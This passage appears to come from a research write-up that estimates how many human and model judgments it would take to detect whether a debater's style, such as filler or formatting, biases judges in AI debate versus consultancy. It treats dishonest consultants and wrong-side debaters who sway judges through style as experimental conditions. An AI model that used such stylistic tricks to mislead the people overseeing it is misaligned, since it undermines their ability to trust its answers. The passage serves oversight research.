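*n* = 7.85 × (0.1344 + 0.1771 + 0.1924 + 0.2016) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 2,200

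The study needs about 2,200 judgments per cell, or nearly 8,900 in total. That is more than eight times as many per cell as it would take to detect the original ten-point gain, because the difference is half as large and its error comes from four estimates instead of two.

Collecting 8,900 judgments would take a lot of time but is feasible. Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 human judgments over their whole project, which took more than a thousand hours of judges' time. At the same pace, 8,900 would take about 1,400 hours.

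Finding enough questions may be harder than finding enough people. Khan and colleagues could use only 200 questions with human judges, because each judge may see a story only once and many questions failed the quality checks. With 200 questions, a correlation of 0.05 between verdicts on the same question would raise the number of judgments needed per cell from 2,200 to about 4,700. With a correlation of 0.1, power would stay below 80% however many people judged each question. A decisive study would therefore need more stories as well as more judges.

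The closest existing experiment is Khan's pilot on argument length, which collected 578 judgments on 32 questions with short or long arguments. If it split them evenly between the two lengths and the two protocols, each combination had about 145 judgments, enough to detect a change of about 17 points in debate's accuracy gain. The pilot lengthened the arguments on both sides, so it could not have shown the effect of lengthening only the wrong side's.

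Elasky and colleagues ran an experiment with the right structure, but they varied the judge's instructions instead of the debaters' style. For the smaller Qwen judge, simpler instructions raised macro-F1 by 8.2 points in consultancy and by only 1.4 in debate. This halved debate's gain over consultancy, although debate's score did not fall. An experiment that changed the instructions only in debates would not have shown this.

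The amount of judging needed also depends on which side gets the style. If only wrong answers have it, consultancies with an honest consultant are the same in both conditions, so model judges need to read them only once. Human judges would still have to see as many honest consultants as dishonest ones, because otherwise they could learn that a consultant is usually lying.

### Effects too small to matter

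Studies of bias in model judges often have the opposite problem. Soumik estimates that the 400 items in his main comparison of prompting methods were enough to detect changes of 4 to 5 points. With two separate groups of 400 judgments and similar accuracy, the smallest detectable difference would be about 9 points. His comparison is more sensitive because each judge sees the same items under every method, so only verdicts that change between methods add error.

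Bias studies with thousands of items can detect effects too small to matter much in a debate. Five thousand independent comparisons between equally good answers are enough to detect that a style wins 52% of the time. Under the log-odds model, that style would lower debate accuracy from 84% to 82.9% if the wrong side always used it. Detecting this drop directly, with separate groups of judges, would take about 18,000 judgments per group, and no debate experiment so far could have detected it.

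For this reason, Lukassen and colleagues combined their significance test with a margin of practical importance, 5 changed verdicts in 100 beyond chance. They call the margin a judgment call and also report results for margins of 2 and 10. The choice of margin barely changed the ranking of their tests, and the effect of emotional tone exceeded even the margin of 10 for all eight typed decision models.

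Five changed verdicts in 100 is a sensible margin for choosing a judge, but the break-even win rate is a more natural margin for debate. Llama 3.3 70B preferred filler in 72% of Soumik's 50 pairs, with an interval of about 60% to 84%. This includes 67%, the break-even level for Khan's human judges. With 400 pairs, the same result would have an interval of 68% to 76%, just above that level. But the break-even level could be anywhere from 59% to 75%, so beyond a few hundred pairs, adding debate data would help more than adding bias data.

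Showing that a style does no important harm also takes a large sample. A non-significant result isn't enough, as Soumik points out about his own. The whole confidence interval for the harm has to fall below the smallest harm that would matter. Even if style had no effect, a two-by-two study would need about 2,050 judgments per cell for an 80% chance of ruling out a five-point reduction in debate's gain.

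### What model judges can replace

If the judge in the intended debate is a model, model judgments are direct evidence, and a two-by-two study becomes cheap. Suppose adding the style changes 9% of a judge's verdicts in debate (8% from right to wrong and 1% the other way) and 4% in consultancy (3% and 1%). Accuracy again falls by 7 points in debate and 2 in consultancy. Because the same judge reads both versions of every argument, about 400 questions, or 1,600 judgments, would be enough. Lukassen and colleagues paid between $0.31 and $7.28 per thousand judgments for 2026 language models, and at those prices the judging would cost less than $12. Debate transcripts would raise the cost because they are longer than the answers in those tests and have to be generated, but the study would still cost far less than one with human judges.

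Repeating a judgment adds little information, however. The 2026 language models gave the same verdict on 91% to 98% of the open-ended prompts when they received them again, so a hundred readings of one debate provide less information than readings of a hundred different debates. Using many different models doesn't fully solve this. Lukassen and colleagues found that language models and typed decision models tended to change their verdicts on the same prompts, and the effects of a prompt on the two kinds of judge had a correlation of 0.95. Fifteen model judges may therefore make the same mistake for the same reason, so new questions and rewrites add more information than new judges.

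For debates that people will judge, model judges are most useful for preparation. Researchers can use them to compare many styles on many questions and find the few that change verdicts. They could then test those few styles with human judges, after people have checked that the rewrites kept the content.

We can't use model judges to measure how strongly people react. In Carro's study, the same kind of debate that made people more accurate made some model judges less accurate, so even the direction of an effect can differ between them. There is also little human data. In Soumik's test of formatting, for example, people chose Markdown 57% of the time, but they gave only 60 verdicts. Even if those verdicts were independent, the confidence interval would run from about 44% to 70%, so people might slightly dislike Markdown or prefer it strongly enough to cancel debate's gain over consultancy.
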